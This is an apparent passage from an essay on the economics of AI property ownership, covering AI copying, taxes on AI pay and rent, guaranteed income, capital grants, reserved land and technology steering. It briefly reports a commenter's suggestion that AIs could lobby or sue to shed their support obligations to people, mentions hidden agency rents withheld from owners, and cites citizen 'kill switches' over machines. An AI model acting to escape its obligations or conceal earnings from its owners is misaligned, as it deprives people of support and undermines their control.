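But retirees vote, and the workers who support them expect to be old one day. A commenter on Patel's essay writes that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept political power. The commenter also thinks AIs might not even need to leave, since they could go to court or lobby to change which people they have to support.

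### Would ownership start a population race?

AIs that own their earnings can spend them on running copies of themselves. An AI that earns $50,000 a year and costs $10,000 a year to run can pay for four more AIs for a year. If every AI does this each year, and pay falls with the square root of their number as before, there will be about 20 AIs for each original one after four years. Each will earn about $11,000, which leaves only about $1,000 to tax or save after running costs.

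However, profit-seeking owners would copy AIs to the same extent. Legal ownership for AIs makes the outcome worse mainly by allowing them to buy land. In the earlier example, AIs that shared all the rent could reach 100 times their original number, instead of 25 times.

A law could let AIs earn wages and own computers but not land or power stations. AI Frontiers prefers narrow restrictions like this to general bans, and suggests barring AIs from voting, or from holding bank accounts or shares. A ban on owning land would be hard to enforce if AIs could control companies, because a title deed doesn't show who controls the company that owns the land.

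### Taxes and a guaranteed income

People may need another source of income whether or not AIs can own property. Korinek's 2018 slides list a regular subsistence income, resources reserved for people and efforts to steer technology as options. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares schemes by how much control they give people over capital, but leaves out how governments would raise the money. The table compares the proposals by what must keep working for each to succeed.

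| Policy | What people get | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI wealth | money for other policies | a state that can find the wealth and collect |
| Guaranteed income | regular cash | the tax, and the political will to pay |
| State investment fund | dividends or services | honest managers, and a government that serves citizens |
| Grants of capital | shares of their own | property law, honest managers, limits on selling |
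| Reserved resources | land and energy | protection from seizure |
| Steering technology | work that still pays | agreement among firms and countries |

What a government taxes can matter more than the tax rate. Suppose there are 25 AIs for each original one, each paid its running cost of $10,000, and landowners receive $250,000 in rent. A 20% tax on AI pay would stop copying at 16 AIs. It would raise $40,000 but cut rent by $50,000, so people would lose more than they get back if they own the land. A 20% tax on rent would raise $50,000 without affecting the number of AIs. A tax on AI pay makes more sense if AIs own the land, because the AIs would then bear most of the cost.

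Agency rents are harder to tax than either, because nobody declares them and the owner may not know that anything is missing. Legal ownership could help by giving AIs a reason to hold their wealth openly, if the tax is low enough.

A guaranteed income has to keep up with the prices of the things people need. Suppose everyone receives $20,000 a year, adjusted for average inflation, and spends $2,000 of it on the land and energy behind their food and housing. If those resources become 5% more expensive each year relative to other goods, buying the same amount of them will take the whole annual payment in less than 50 years. Paying people a fixed share of total rent would avoid this, because the payment would rise with the price of land.

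Many people also worry that governments will stop supporting citizens once they no longer need their work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports large groups whose work it doesn't value much, including the old and the disabled. In all these countries, though, most voters work or have worked, so the evidence comes from governments that still depend on human labour.

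### Capital and reserved resources

Grants of capital give people income that doesn't depend on a yearly budget. Trammell and Ho note that shareholders can still vote and collect dividends if a company moves abroad, while a government can tax and regulate only business within its borders. A state investment fund has the same advantage, but the government controls the investments. Such a fund might be better at buying into private firms that small investors can't invest in.

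Grants of capital also slow the shift of wealth to AIs more than payments that people spend. Suppose people and AIs each own half of everything, and human wealth grows by 5% a year while AI wealth grows by 9%. If people spend the proceeds of a tax on AI wealth, the tax must be 4% a year to keep people's share from falling. If they receive the proceeds as capital that they can't sell, a 2% tax is enough.

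Trammell and Ho argue that if a government gave people cash instead of shares, many would save too little, because they grew up in a world where they could live by working. They add that widespread ownership may protect even those who own nothing, by keeping power from concentrating in a few hands. A government that gave out shares would also have to stop people from borrowing against them, because borrowers who defaulted would lose their shares just as if they had sold them.

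As an extreme form of control, Trammell and Ho describe "kill switches" that would let each citizen shut down some machines, much as striking workers withdraw their labour. How much power this gives people depends on which machines they control. Stopping 2% of ordinary factories would reduce the economy's output by about 2%, but the loss would be far larger if that 2% included the power stations. The switches would also be a tempting target for sabotage, and Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly as an illustration.

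Reserving land and energy for people requires the fewest institutions. If people can't sell their land, they can't lose it by overspending, but the reserve would also have to be exempt from property tax.

The cost of reserving land and energy for people would grow over time. If payments for land and energy make up 5% of output, reserving a tenth of these resources costs AIs and other users at most about 0.5% of output. If those payments rise to 50% of output, the same reserve costs up to 5%, and the gain from taking it is ten times as large.

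### Steering technology

Steering the development of technology could make the other policies less necessary if it kept human work valuable. For example, governments could fund machines that need human technicians and discourage machines that replace them.

The policy is hard to sustain because every firm gains by ignoring it. If a technician costs $100 an hour and a robot could do the same work for $10, a firm saves $90 an hour by using the robot. A country that allows this will attract business from countries that don't. Robots are easier to discourage before they exist, since nobody has invested in them yet. Once one country has developed them, the others would have to keep them out indefinitely or pay their technicians from some other source.
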